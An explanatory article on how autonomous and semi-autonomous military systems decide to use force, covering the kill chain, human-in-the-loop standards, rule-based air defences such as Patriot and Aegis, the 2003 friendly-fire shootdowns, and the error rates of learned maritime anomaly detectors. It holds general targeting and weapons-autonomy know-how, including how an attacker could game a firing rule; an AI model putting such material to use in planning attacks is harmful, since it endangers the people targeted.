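# Decision-making and human judgement in autonomous military systems

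## What does an uncrewed military system decide, and where does a person come in?

Uncrewed military systems are vehicles, vessels and aircraft with no person aboard. An operator steers some of them by radio, and others run on their own software for part or all of a mission. That software already steers, searches and tracks. Governments, lawyers and engineers disagree about how much of the decision to use force the software may also take over, and what a person must still do.

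Software decides only in the sense that it computes one of several possible outputs, and that output turns a rudder, sends an alert or fires a gun. Deciding in this sense does not imply understanding or intent.

### From detection to the use of force

Military writers use the term "kill chain" for the sequence of steps that leads to a strike. They divide it in different ways, but five steps cover most versions: detecting an object, identifying it, selecting it as a target, engaging it (applying force to it) and assessing the result.

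The following example of these steps is invented, including its numbers. An uncrewed patrol vessel is guarding a supply ship when a boat with 4 people aboard appears 6 km from the ship, closing at 20 metres a second. After 200 seconds the boat reaches a warning line 2 km from the ship. At the same speed, it would reach the ship 100 seconds later. If the boat is hostile and gets through, the expected loss is 10 lives on the ship. The defenders do not know whether the people in the boat are attackers, fishermen or a crew with a broken radio.

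| Step | In the patrol case | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Radar picks up a moving object | Find the object and track its course and speed |
| Identify | Camera images suggest a small motor boat; it does not answer calls | Classify the object and alert an operator |
| Select | This boat becomes a target | Rank targets that a person has chosen or, in an autonomous weapon, make the choice |
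| Engage | The patrol vessel fires | Time the shot and guide the munition |
| Assess | The boat has stopped, turned or sunk, or it is still coming | Report changes in its course and condition |

Most of the right-hand column follows a list in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets United States policy on such weapons. The directive allows a "semi-autonomous" weapon to acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to operators, prioritise the selected targets, time the shot and home in on them, provided that an operator decides which targets to select. A weapon can therefore automate nearly every step from finding a target to hitting it without counting as autonomous, because the categories differ only in who selects the target.

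Under the Department of Defense's definitions, a person can select either an individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular flotilla of enemy vessels, but not a general class or type of target. An operator who marks the approaching boat on a screen has selected it, even if software does the rest. If an officer instead authorised fire, the evening before, on any fast boat that crosses the 2 km line without answering, the officer has described a class, and the software picks out the boat that fits. The definitions do not settle some cases between these two. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a drone swarm that a brigade launches against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, it is uncertain whether a drone hunting for one of them is still attacking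 the target that a person chose.

Assessment gets less attention than the other steps, although it restarts the chain. After the patrol vessel has fired, the boat may have stopped with wounded people aboard, and the grounds for the first shot may not justify a second. An operator's approval of one burst does not cover the next. AI is used in this step too. Just Security cites the war in Iran as evidence that AI already automates or advises on parts of the chain before and after a weapon is fired.

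### Remote control, decision support and autonomous weapons

Under remote control, an operator who is not aboard controls the platform. If it is armed, the operator can also watch the video feed, choose the target and fire. The distance changes the risk to the operator and makes the radio link essential, but the operator makes much the same decisions as they would on board.

A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to a person, who decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such software to the 1970s, when it relied on intricate decision trees. The paper explains the software's role using the observe-orient-decide-act loop, a model of decision-making introduced by the American colonel John Boyd. The software helps people observe and orient by parsing raw intelligence and assembling a picture of the situation, and it can then rank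 possible courses of action. The Israel Defense Forces use one such system, a database called Lavender. According to journalists who interviewed Israeli intelligence analysts, it scores individuals on features such as calling patterns, social-media connections and frequent changes of residence, and flags those with the highest scores for possible attack. A companion system, Gospel, proposes buildings, tunnels and other infrastructure as targets. Israel maintains that a person must approve any destructive action.

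An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The person who activates it may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where, according to a November 2026 Anews report on treaty talks. Such weapons predate the current debate. From the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy radar emitters, and according to Just Security it arguably met the Pentagon's current definition of an autonomous weapon. Wood and colleagues give long-range anti-ship missiles that can pick out a specific target within a group of ships as another example.

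Decision-support software and limited autonomous weapons tend to fail in different ways. With decision support, Wood and colleagues worry most about people who formally make the decision but in practice leave it to the machine. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. With limited autonomous weapons, they see the main problems as reliability, predictability and mistaken targeting. The distinction is useful, but the problems overlap, because a person supervising an autonomous weapon can also trust it too readily.

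The labels depend on how a force uses a weapon as well as on what the weapon can do. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets by themselves, as supervised by an operator. Yet in a 2023 interview that Just Security cites, the company's chief executive described an operator who must make the final decision on each attack. The Turkish manufacturer of the Kargu-2 drone intends a human operator to carry out the drone's strikes, but United Nations investigators reported in 2021 that it had engaged retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted as a fully autonomous weapon, but the manufacturer disputes this. The patrol vessel in the invented case could leave harbour under remote control, send alerts to an operator during the day and guard the ship autonomously at night, with no change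 to its hardware.

None of these arrangements requires artificial intelligence in the current sense of software that learns from data. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told reporters that autonomous weapons are "certainly not synonymous with artificial intelligence", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Autonomy concerns how tasks are divided between person and machine after activation, and the machine's software can do its share with or without AI. A missile that homes in on radar signals can in principle work from a fixed list of frequencies, while South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile carries an algorithm that its developers trained on more than 800,000 images. Militaries also have plenty of AI that is not part of a weapon, such as programs that translate and summarise intercepted speech. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, quoted a defence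 official who expected AI to play a growing role but not to be used in every autonomous weapon.

### In, on and out of the loop

A person is in the loop if the system needs their approval for each action. A person is on the loop if they supervise a system that acts by itself and can stop it. People are out of the loop if nobody can intervene after activation. The Pentagon roughly calls weapons with a person in the loop "semi-autonomous" and those with a person on the loop "operator-supervised autonomous".

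If the operator doesn't answer the patrol vessel's request to fire on the boat, because they are busy, unsure or cut off, the vessel holds fire with a person in the loop but fires with a person on the loop. Supervision also needs a working link, so jamming can move a person from on the loop to out of it within a second, unless the designers have made the vessel hold fire when it loses contact. Similarly, the Department of Defense requires a weapon to break off an engagement or obtain further input from an operator if it cannot complete the engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended.

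Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a person in the loop. American officials often speak as if it did.

### The pressures for more autonomy

Jamming is one of three features of recent warfare that push people from approving attacks towards supervising them, or out of the loop altogether. When jamming cuts the radio link, an operator can neither approve nor veto an attack, so Ukrainian firms sell "last mile" modules that let a drone complete its attack after it loses contact. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators still chose the final target groups on their screens, but Just Security reports that each drone could correct its flight path after losing the signal. Russia's V2U, a munition that can search for its target in flight, reportedly goes further and selects targets on its own,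 though that account rests on Ukrainian intelligence.

The other two are short warning times and large numbers of drones. David Omand, a former director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, emphasizes both in Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*, an essay based on a June 2026 talk. A hypersonic missile may hit only seconds after the radar warning, and a swarm can contain more drones than a person can follow. Omand imagines a British or French warship facing such a swarm in the Strait of Hormuz. He concludes that people's role is shifting from making each decision to setting the rules in advance and monitoring.

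American planners have begun to write in similar terms. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, covers a revision of US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The revised text describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the force may have to adopt completely autonomous systems because of the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, because the doctrine concerns future systems and the official was describing current practice.

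These pressures are real, but they justify different kinds of machine. A last-mile module need only follow a target that a person has already picked. Defence against an incoming missile needs speed, and the missile has no one aboard. In the patrol case, a single boat takes 200 seconds to reach the warning line, which gives an operator with a working link some time to look, call and warn. If 20 boats came at once (again an illustrative number), the same operator would have an average of 10 seconds for each. So the case for removing the operator here rests on jamming and the number of boats, and hardly at all on the speed of one boat.

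### What the law and the standards ask

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others. Three of its duties matter most for a decision to fire. Distinction requires attackers to target only military objectives. Proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take all feasible steps to spare civilians. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* argues that such duties require human judgement because someone has to weigh context, intent and likely outcomes.

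Three competing standards address how much human judgement is needed, and when. Many campaigners demand meaningful human control, which means that people have enough understanding of a weapon, enough time and enough power over it to direct its use of force and answer for it. United Nations drafts use the standard of context-appropriate human judgement and control, under which the form and timing of the human role vary with the circumstances. The United States asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard that does not require a person to approve each engagement. States have not agreed whether new rules on the subject should bind them.

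### Four ways of deciding

Whatever the person's role, the software has to turn sensor data into an action. In a rule-based system, people write the conditions for each action in advance. For example, if the boat crosses the 2 km line and has not answered, the system sounds the siren. Rules of this kind work well for the simple, tightly constrained autonomous weapons that armed forces have fielded for decades.

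Learned detection replaces some of the handwritten conditions with a model trained on examples. The model may recognise objects, such as a tank in a video frame, or detect anomalies by learning what is normal and flagging what departs from it. Armed forces already use learned models, mostly to sort intelligence and propose targets.

Values-based decision-making means choosing among actions by weighing considerations, such as civilian harm and military effect, that people have ranked or weighted beforehand. Omand, in Engelsberg Ideas, proposes that commanders assign the weights and the machine apply and log them. He chaired a commission that concluded in 2014 that nobody could programme autonomous weapons for ground operations to comply with the Geneva Conventions. He has since changed his mind, but he cites no trial of a system that does what he describes. He thinks it would be easier to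 start at sea than in a crowded city, but his example is a tethered mine in a declared minefield, which is a simpler case than a boat with four unknown people in it. Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* to the UK Parliament, said that a critical issue in the debate is whether any system can or should make ethical decisions at all.

Strategic reasoning means choosing an action based on how an adversary will interpret it and respond. A shot across the bow might turn the boat away, or it might convince a nervous crew that they are under attack. Weapons that reason this way are also only a proposal. The company Scale AI promotes a related idea called "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out multi-step tasks and suggest courses of action to commanders, but drafting a plan is a different skill from predicting how an enemy will interpret it.

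Real systems mix these methods. MetaConstellation, a data platform from the American company Palantir, uses learned models to detect and track objects in images and, according to the company, notifies operators when conditions they have set are met. The progression from rules to strategic reasoning is only a proposed line of development, and the later methods would not make the earlier ones redundant. A patrol vessel that weighed lives against each other would still need a detector to estimate how likely the boat is to be hostile, and fixed rules for when it must never fire.

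## How do rule-based systems decide to fire, and where do the rules fail?

A rule-based system is built from condition-action rules, each of which specifies an action to take when certain conditions are true. Suppose the patrol vessel in the invented case has a single rule for opening fire, with illustrative numbers. It fires on any boat that is moving faster than 15 metres a second, is heading for the supply ship, has not answered a hail and has crossed the 2 km line. The software checks these four conditions many times a minute and fires when all of them are true at the same time.

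Now suppose the boat is a rescue launch on its way to collect a sick sailor from the supply ship. It is travelling at 20 metres a second because the sailor is in danger, and it doesn't answer because its radio is dead. It meets every condition, so the vessel fires on it. The software has worked as written. The fault is in the rule, which infers hostile intent from four things that sensors can measure because they can't measure intent itself.

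### State machines and behaviour trees

A single rule takes no account of what the vessel has already done. A finite-state machine does, because the system is always in one of a fixed list of states. Each state has its own actions, and written conditions move the system from one state to another. A more careful designer might give the patrol vessel four states (the distances are again illustrative):

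| State | What the vessel does | What moves it to another state |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol | Circles the supply ship | A boat comes within 6 km: go to Track |
| Track | Follows the boat on radar and hails it | The boat answers: go to Patrol. It crosses the 2 km line without answering: go to Warn |
| Warn | Sounds the siren and flashes its lights | The boat turns back across the 2 km line: go to Track. It comes within 1 km: go to Engage |
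| Engage | Fires | The boat stops or turns away: go to Track |

This version gives the rescue launch 50 seconds of warning before the vessel fires, which may be enough for its crew to stop.

State machines have trouble when several conditions hold at once. *Rule-Based Conflict-Free Decision Framework in Swarm Confrontation* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in drones that fight in teams. Each drone moves between five states: searching, tracking, escaping, calling for help and supporting a teammate. If a drone has an enemy in view while a teammate needs help, its rules point to two states. It may then switch rapidly between them, which the paper calls jitter, or get stuck in a state it should leave, which is deadlock. The patrol vessel would jitter if a boat weaved along the 2 km line, because its siren would start or stop at each crossing. Engineers often remedy this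 with separate thresholds for entering and leaving a state, such as starting the warning at 2 km and ending it at 2.3 km.

Dong and colleagues propose a more ambitious remedy, in which a neural network estimates the probability of each possible next state and the drone switches to the most probable one. They report that this outperformed other methods in experiments. People still define the states and the permitted transitions between them, but learned weights now determine which transition the drone makes. This makes the drone steadier, but it also makes it harder for an engineer to explain why the drone made a particular transition.

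A behaviour tree arranges conditions and actions in branches, which the software rechecks from the top many times a second. Two kinds of branching point do most of the work. A sequence runs its steps in order and stops as soon as one fails. A fallback tries its options in order until one succeeds. The patrol vessel's tree could be a fallback with three options:

1. If the boat has answered, resume the patrol.
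2. If the boat is within 1 km and an operator has approved, fire.
3. Otherwise, sound the siren and hold fire.

The second option is itself a sequence, so it fails if approval is missing, and the vessel moves on to the siren. The order of the branches sets their priority, and a designer can add a branch for boats with rescue markings without rewriting the others. Game developers made behaviour trees popular, and roboticists adopted them. Armed forces rarely publish how their weapons' software is organised, so outsiders can't easily tell which of them use behaviour trees.

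### Rules in fielded weapons

The United States Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships against aircraft and missiles, runs on if-then rules called "doctrine statements", which the crew writes (Montgomery, 2019, *Trust in the Machine*, Naval War College). Its radar can follow more than 100 objects at once. The rules sort each radar contact by its position, course and speed, by whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater, and by its reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal. This signal asks an aircraft's transponder for a code, and a friendly aircraft should send back the right one. Before a deployment, the crew writes statements for the threats it expects in the region, and it should revise them when the ship moves to another region.

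Aegis can detect a missile and fire at it without human intervention, but the Navy chooses not to run it that way. According to Montgomery, the crew writes a pause for human approval into the doctrine statements, and a keyed switch can disable the missile launchers.

Patriot, the United States Army's ground-based air defence system, compares an object's speed, altitude and transponder signal with stored profiles and marks a match as hostile on the operators' screens. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) describe a crew in which one officer identifies targets and decides whether to engage, while an assistant fires the missile. The slides distinguish management by consent, with a person in the loop, from management by exception, with a person on the loop. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, has described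 "automated operations" that a human can override.

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a warship's last defence against missiles. In its automatic mode, it searches for fast objects closing on the ship, decides which are threats, and fires at them. The crew's main decision is whether to switch that mode on, because they have only seconds to act once a missile is in range.

The Harpy, an Israeli anti-radar drone, circles over an area, listens for radar signals and dives on a source that matches its stored list. A radar signal is good evidence that a radar is there, but the rule does not account for people nearby. The radar's crew can also defeat the drone by switching the radar off.

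### The 2003 Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were used to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal much as the Harpy does. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened its defended areas, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. But the batteries also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. Breaking Defense counts 11 Patriot launches, so nearly one in five hit a friendly aircraft.

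The first was a British Tornado. A Patriot missile hit it on the night of 22 March as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Royal Air Force board of inquiry's findings, set out in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer identified anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria covered the many types of such missile in use around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The board concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and reflected the known threat from Iraq. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the software took into account speed, range, altitude, angle of descent and that the Tornado was one of a pair.

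The Tornado sent no IFF reply because its transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the Patriot battery did not have it loaded. The board thought this had made the accident more likely.

The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried it, got no reply and had about a minute to decide. They were monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time, according to FlightGlobal. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry describes the crew's battery as operating "autonomously", meaning apart from its headquarters, not under software control. The crew had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust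 the system. Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, but the board found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

American investigators put more weight on the transponder. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), they concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, and found no negligence. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the crew's training. The British account is more useful to anyone writing such rules, because transponders will sometimes fail, and a rule that counts silence as evidence of an attack makes an ordinary fault a reason to fire. The same problem arises in the patrol case, where the rescue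 launch's radio is dead.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which recorded it as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading towards it. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered two launches. But two batteries with similar radars and criteria can easily make the same mistake, so the second report was weaker confirmation than it seemed. The published summary did not explain why the operators mistook a jet for a faster missile.

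According to the official findings on the two shootdowns, a crew launched one missile and a command centre ordered the others. People made the decision to fire, but they relied on a label they had little means of checking. These findings don't fit Montgomery's description of Patriot in 2003 as a system that crews supervised but generally allowed to act without their input. John Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, argued in a passage quoted by Breaking Defense that a poorly trained crew makes an automated system "de facto fully automated".

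The Defense Science Board also pointed to the number of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, compared with nine missile engagements. With some 60 Patriot units in the area, batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If, for illustration, there were 2 million such observations and the software mislabelled one in 100,000 as a missile, there would be 20 false alarms alongside nine real missiles. About two in three missile symbols would then be wrong, even though the software was right about friendly aircraft 99.999% of the time. The same criteria would have worked far better in the heavy missile attack for which the system was designed.

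### What changed afterwards

After the F/A-18 was lost, Patriot operators were ordered not to use the fully automatic modes, according to Montgomery. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted the military to fix the encrypted IFF system, which had already performed poorly in exercises, and to set up safe corridors for returning aircraft.

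The British changes focused on the aircraft. The commander of the RAF's Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. FlightGlobal reported that the RAF would also fit new IFF equipment to all its Tornado GR4s.

The crews' training also needed improvement. According to a July 2003 Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had faded. Researchers from the Army's laboratory also found that crews had done what they were trained to do, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. The researchers recommended redesigning the automation around effective operator control. Hawley later wrote in *Controlling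 armed robots* that the Army was moving away from the fully automatic mode, "albeit slowly".

More operator control can delay a system's response. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to involve missiles and aircraft at the same time, which would give crews more to check and no extra time to do it. Montgomery imagines an American destroyer that has less than five seconds to respond to supersonic missiles and is lost because its launchers could not fire until a person acted.

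### Strengths and weaknesses of rules

People can read a rule before they use it, test it against chosen cases and trace a decision back to it afterwards. The patrol rule has four yes-or-no conditions, so an engineer could test all 16 combinations in an afternoon. Tracing was useful in the Tornado inquiry, where investigators could identify the criteria that the aircraft had met and say what was wrong with them.

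Automated classification can also be right when people are wrong. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Montgomery reports that the ship's computer records showed Aegis had correctly classified the aircraft's transponder signal and tracked it climbing, but the crew took the aircraft for a hostile fighter. Trusting the machine might have saved the passengers, as she argues, but the crew of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, also identified the airliner correctly, with a less advanced radar. Its captain compared the aircraft with the expected signs of a threat and found that none of them fitted. Unlike the Sides, the Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats at the time.

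One rule is easier to understand than many rules working together. Montgomery interviewed Aegis operators and found that they lacked trust in the system, partly because they didn't fully understand how its doctrine statements interacted. Each extra yes-or-no condition doubles the number of combinations, so 20 conditions produce more than a million. In *Artificial Intelligence Approaches To UCAV Autonomy*, a paper on uncrewed combat aircraft, Husain and Porter (2017) argue that this growth makes rules impractical for complex missions, and that designers cannot imagine every situation anyway. They add that rules depend on particular sensors, so a sensor upgrade can mean rewriting many rules. They propose a learned controller instead. Husain worked for an AI company, SparkCognition, and had a commercial interest in this alternative. Even so, the proposed controller keeps fixed limits that it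 may not exceed. Rules that forbid an action are easier to write than rules that choose the right one, and later proposals would use such prohibitions to build ethical limits into a weapon's software.

An enemy can also learn the rule. An attacker who knew that the patrol vessel ignored boats slower than 15 metres a second could approach at 14 and speed up at the last moment. If the designers lowered the threshold, the vessel would fire on more fishermen. If they exempted boats with rescue markings, the attacker could paint some on. Each change makes either missed attackers or mistaken attacks less likely, and the other more likely. Patriot's designers chose broad criteria to catch every missile, which made mistaken attacks more likely. Keeping the rule secret helps, but an enemy can work it out by sending harmless boats towards the vessel and watching how it responds.

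### Why the sea and the air suit rules better than cities

In 2026, rule-based systems still operate in the air defences of warships and ground forces, and in munitions that hunt for radars. In these settings, a few measurements can reveal a lot about a target. For example, hardly anything except a missile skims the waves towards a warship at supersonic speed. In a city, it often matters whether a person is carrying a rifle or a tool, or is trying to surrender. Radar can't measure these things, and there may be civilians behind a nearby wall.

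Open water and open sky are easier for these rules only when they are fairly empty. The airliner that the Vincennes destroyed was flying in a commercial air corridor, and the Tornado was in airspace full of coalition aircraft. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea after a Houthi attack, shooting one down. The ship had identified that jet as an anti-ship cruise missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found the incident avoidable and that miscommunication, rushed training and failed equipment contributed to it. The patrol vessel's four-condition rule might cause few mistakes far from shore, where a fast, silent boat is rare, but at the mouth of a harbour, pilot launches and speedboats could meet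 all four conditions every day.

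## What can learned detection tell a military system, and how often is it wrong?

The rules described so far work on quantities that sensors measure directly, such as speed and distance. A system can act on "a small motor boat" or "an unusual course" only after software has turned camera images and radar tracks into those descriptions. Learned models do this by object recognition or by anomaly detection, which flags unusual behaviour without identifying the behaviour.

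When the unknown boat approaches the supply ship, a recognition model might output "small motor boat" with a score of, say, 0.93. An anomaly detector might flag the boat because few boats in the area head straight for a larger ship at 20 metres a second. Even if both outputs are correct, the people aboard could be attackers, fishermen or a rescue crew.

### Recognising a known class

Developers build a recognition model by collecting images, labelling the objects in them and adjusting the model's weights until its outputs match the labels. Given a new image, the model returns a score for each class on its list. If the list has motor boats, sailing boats and cargo ships but no jet skis, the model will probably miss a jet ski or label it as one of those three.

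The software on Ukrainian drones can tell a tank from a person, but telling a soldier from a civilian "has not been solved", Kateryna Bondar said in the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. Bondar, who studies military AI at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, partly blamed the training footage, most of which came from cheap analogue cameras. Better cameras would help the software recognise uniforms and insignia, but they wouldn't show whether a man in a field jacket is a combatant.

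### Learning what normal traffic looks like

Ship tracking is a good example of anomaly detection because the data are public. Many ships broadcast their identity, position, speed and course over a radio network, the Automatic Identification System (AIS). The review *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (2026) describes five kinds of anomaly in AIS data: leaving the usual route, unexpected activity, arriving late in port, coming close to another vessel and entering a prohibited zone. Either smuggling or engine trouble might explain any of these.

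Written rules can catch some anomalies, but Nguyen, Vadaine and colleagues (2019) point out in *GeoTrackNet* that words like "fast" are relative. They instead use a neural network that learns from past traffic.

The researchers used more than 4.2 million AIS messages. No representative set of labelled anomalies existed, so the network learned only what ships usually do. It divides position into cells of 0.01 degrees, speed into steps of 1 knot and course into steps of 5 degrees, and estimates how probable each value is in the next message. The paper justifies these divisions with the example of a junction where half the ships turn left, half turn right and none go straight on. A model that averaged their positions would rate straight ahead as the most normal course, whereas a model with separate cells gives high probabilities to left and right and almost none to the middle.

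The network then scores a new track. It estimates how probable each message is, given the messages before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole track, but the product soon becomes tiny, so the software adds logarithms instead:

log p(track) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

Here x₁ is the first message, and the vertical bar means "given". Suppose each of four messages from a ship in a shipping lane has a probability of 0.5. The track then has a probability of 0.0625. If the ship instead leaves the lane at the last message, and that message has a probability of 0.001, the track's probability falls to 0.000125, 500 times lower.

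Finally, someone has to set a threshold. The simplest method flags every track whose log probability is below a fixed value. Nguyen and colleagues had used this method before, but it works badly where ships move unpredictably or data are scarce, because the network may give every track there a low probability. GeoTrackNet therefore divides the sea into a grid and compares each message with the usual scores in its grid cell.

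*Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) makes a similar adjustment for the type of ship and its navigational status, such as whether it is at anchor. Separate thresholds made the flagged anomalies more relevant, even with an otherwise standard model. Circling is normal for a trawler over a shoal of fish but would be worth checking in a tanker. In the patrol case, the boat might not broadcast AIS, so the patrol vessel would have a radar track but no declared vessel type to help choose a threshold.

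### Error rates in research

Because real labelled anomalies are scarce, researchers often create their own by altering recorded tracks. *Geometry-Informed Maritime Anomaly Detection Using Probabilistic Roadmaps* (Oliva, Tomei and Setola, 2026) did this with ship tracks from the Baltic Sea. It measured how far each voyage strayed from feasible routes, how much its movement varied and how close it came to submarine cables, then trained a classifier on a balanced mix of ordinary and altered voyages. The classifier's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.837, which means that a randomly chosen altered voyage gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen ordinary one about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

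Performance also depends on the kind of anomaly. *Redefining Maritime Anomaly Detection via Equation-Grounded Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) compared models on data in which 5% of the points were anomalous. One test altered ships' positions but left their speed and course unchanged. The best model, which predicts the next point and flags large prediction errors, had an AUC of about 94%. Several models designed specifically for anomaly detection scored between 44% and 52%, when random guessing would score 50%. Route deviations were easier to detect, so a buyer who saw only those results might not realise that a detector was nearly useless against another kind of anomaly.

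AUC measures how well a detector ranks tracks, not how many alarms a crew should expect. *Federated Learning and Trajectory Compression for Enhanced AIS Coverage* (2025) gives a better idea of the number of alarms, because it ran a detector on a real day of Danish traffic in July 2018. The detector flagged only 3.5% of records (5,920 of 168,829), but they came from 72 of the 94 vessels, or about three in four.

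Most of the flagged records in *Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Movement Data* (2025) came in sequences, because a ship on an odd course sends many odd messages. The paper therefore joins a vessel's flagged records into one event if they are no more than a minute apart. A false-alarm rate means little unless we know whether the researchers counted records, events or vessels.

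### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 10,000 boats pass the supply ship over several months and 10 of them are hostile. The detector catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990, which is about 100 boats. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.) The crew gets about 109 alarms, of which 9, or roughly 8%, are for hostile boats. In probability notation:

P(hostile | alarm) = (0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.083

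About 11 in 12 alarms are false because there are 999 harmless boats for each hostile one. The large number of friendly aircraft around the Patriot batteries had the same effect.

Moving the threshold changes both kinds of error:

| Threshold | Hostile boats caught, of 10 | Harmless boats flagged, of 9,990 | Share of alarms that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6 | 10 (0.1%) | 38% |
| Middle | 9 | 100 (1%) | 8% |
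| Loose | 10 | 500 (5%) | 2% |

The loose threshold catches the one attacker that the middle threshold misses, but it adds 400 false alarms. The strict threshold produces 90 fewer false alarms than the middle one but misses three more attackers. The best threshold depends on what an alarm triggers. If an alarm only turns a camera towards the boat, the loose threshold may be fine. If the vessel fired at every alarm, even the middle threshold would mean attacking about 100 harmless boats to stop 9 hostile ones. The same arithmetic applies to software that scores people, such as the Lavender database.

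A second check can remove most false alarms. Suppose an operator looks at each of the 109 alarms through a camera, identifies 90% of the hostile boats and mistakes 5% of the harmless ones for attackers. About 8 hostile boats and 5 harmless ones are still flagged, so the hostile share rises from 8% to 62%. But this calculation assumes that the operator's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. If the rescue launch's speed and silence mislead both of them, the second check adds little. Something similar happened in 2003, when two Patriot batteries mistook the same jet for a missile.

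### Why an anomaly score is not a probability of hostility

An anomaly score measures how improbable a track would be in normal traffic. The probability that a boat is hostile also depends on how hostile boats move and how common they are, and a model trained only on ordinary traffic has no information about either. A fisherman racing home in an emergency might get an extreme score, while an attacker who stays in the shipping lane at the usual speed might not set off an alarm. The score also does not reveal intent, because people can steer the same course for different reasons.

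*Detection of Abnormal Vessel Behaviours from AIS data using GeoTrackNet* (2020) reports that maritime analysts checked GeoTrackNet's results near Ushant, an island off Brittany, against ships' logs, weather reports and their own knowledge of the area. They attributed one kind of anomaly to extreme weather. Other behaviour looked abnormal because the training data contained too few examples of it. The paper describes anomaly detection as an intermediate step in understanding what is happening at sea, and an analyst still has to find out why a ship behaved oddly.

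Recognition models output scores that look more like probabilities, but these can also be misleading. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the boats it rates as 80% likely to be hostile are hostile. A model can be badly calibrated even if it usually gives hostile boats higher scores than other boats.

One cause is training data with an unrealistic share of hostile boats. A model might be trained on equal numbers of hostile and harmless boats, much as Oliva and colleagues balanced altered and ordinary voyages. If it is perfectly calibrated on those data, an output of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that a boat is hostile. But in the patrol example the starting odds are 1 to 999, so the same evidence gives odds of only 9 to 999. The true probability is about 0.9%, while the screen shows 90%. Engineers can correct for this if they know what share of boats are hostile, but in a war they can only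 estimate that share, and it may change suddenly.

### Changed conditions and deliberate deception

An error rate measured in one setting may not hold in another. The Ushant analysis used messages received by satellite as well as by stations on land, but GeoTrackNet's original training data came only from land stations. Cameras have similar problems. In a test in western Ukraine, described by the Kyiv Independent, a reconnaissance drone photographed a car, and a cheap attack drone then used the pictures to find it. Light rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes before it reached the car. The error only delayed the test, but an armed drone could fly over a town while off course for that long.

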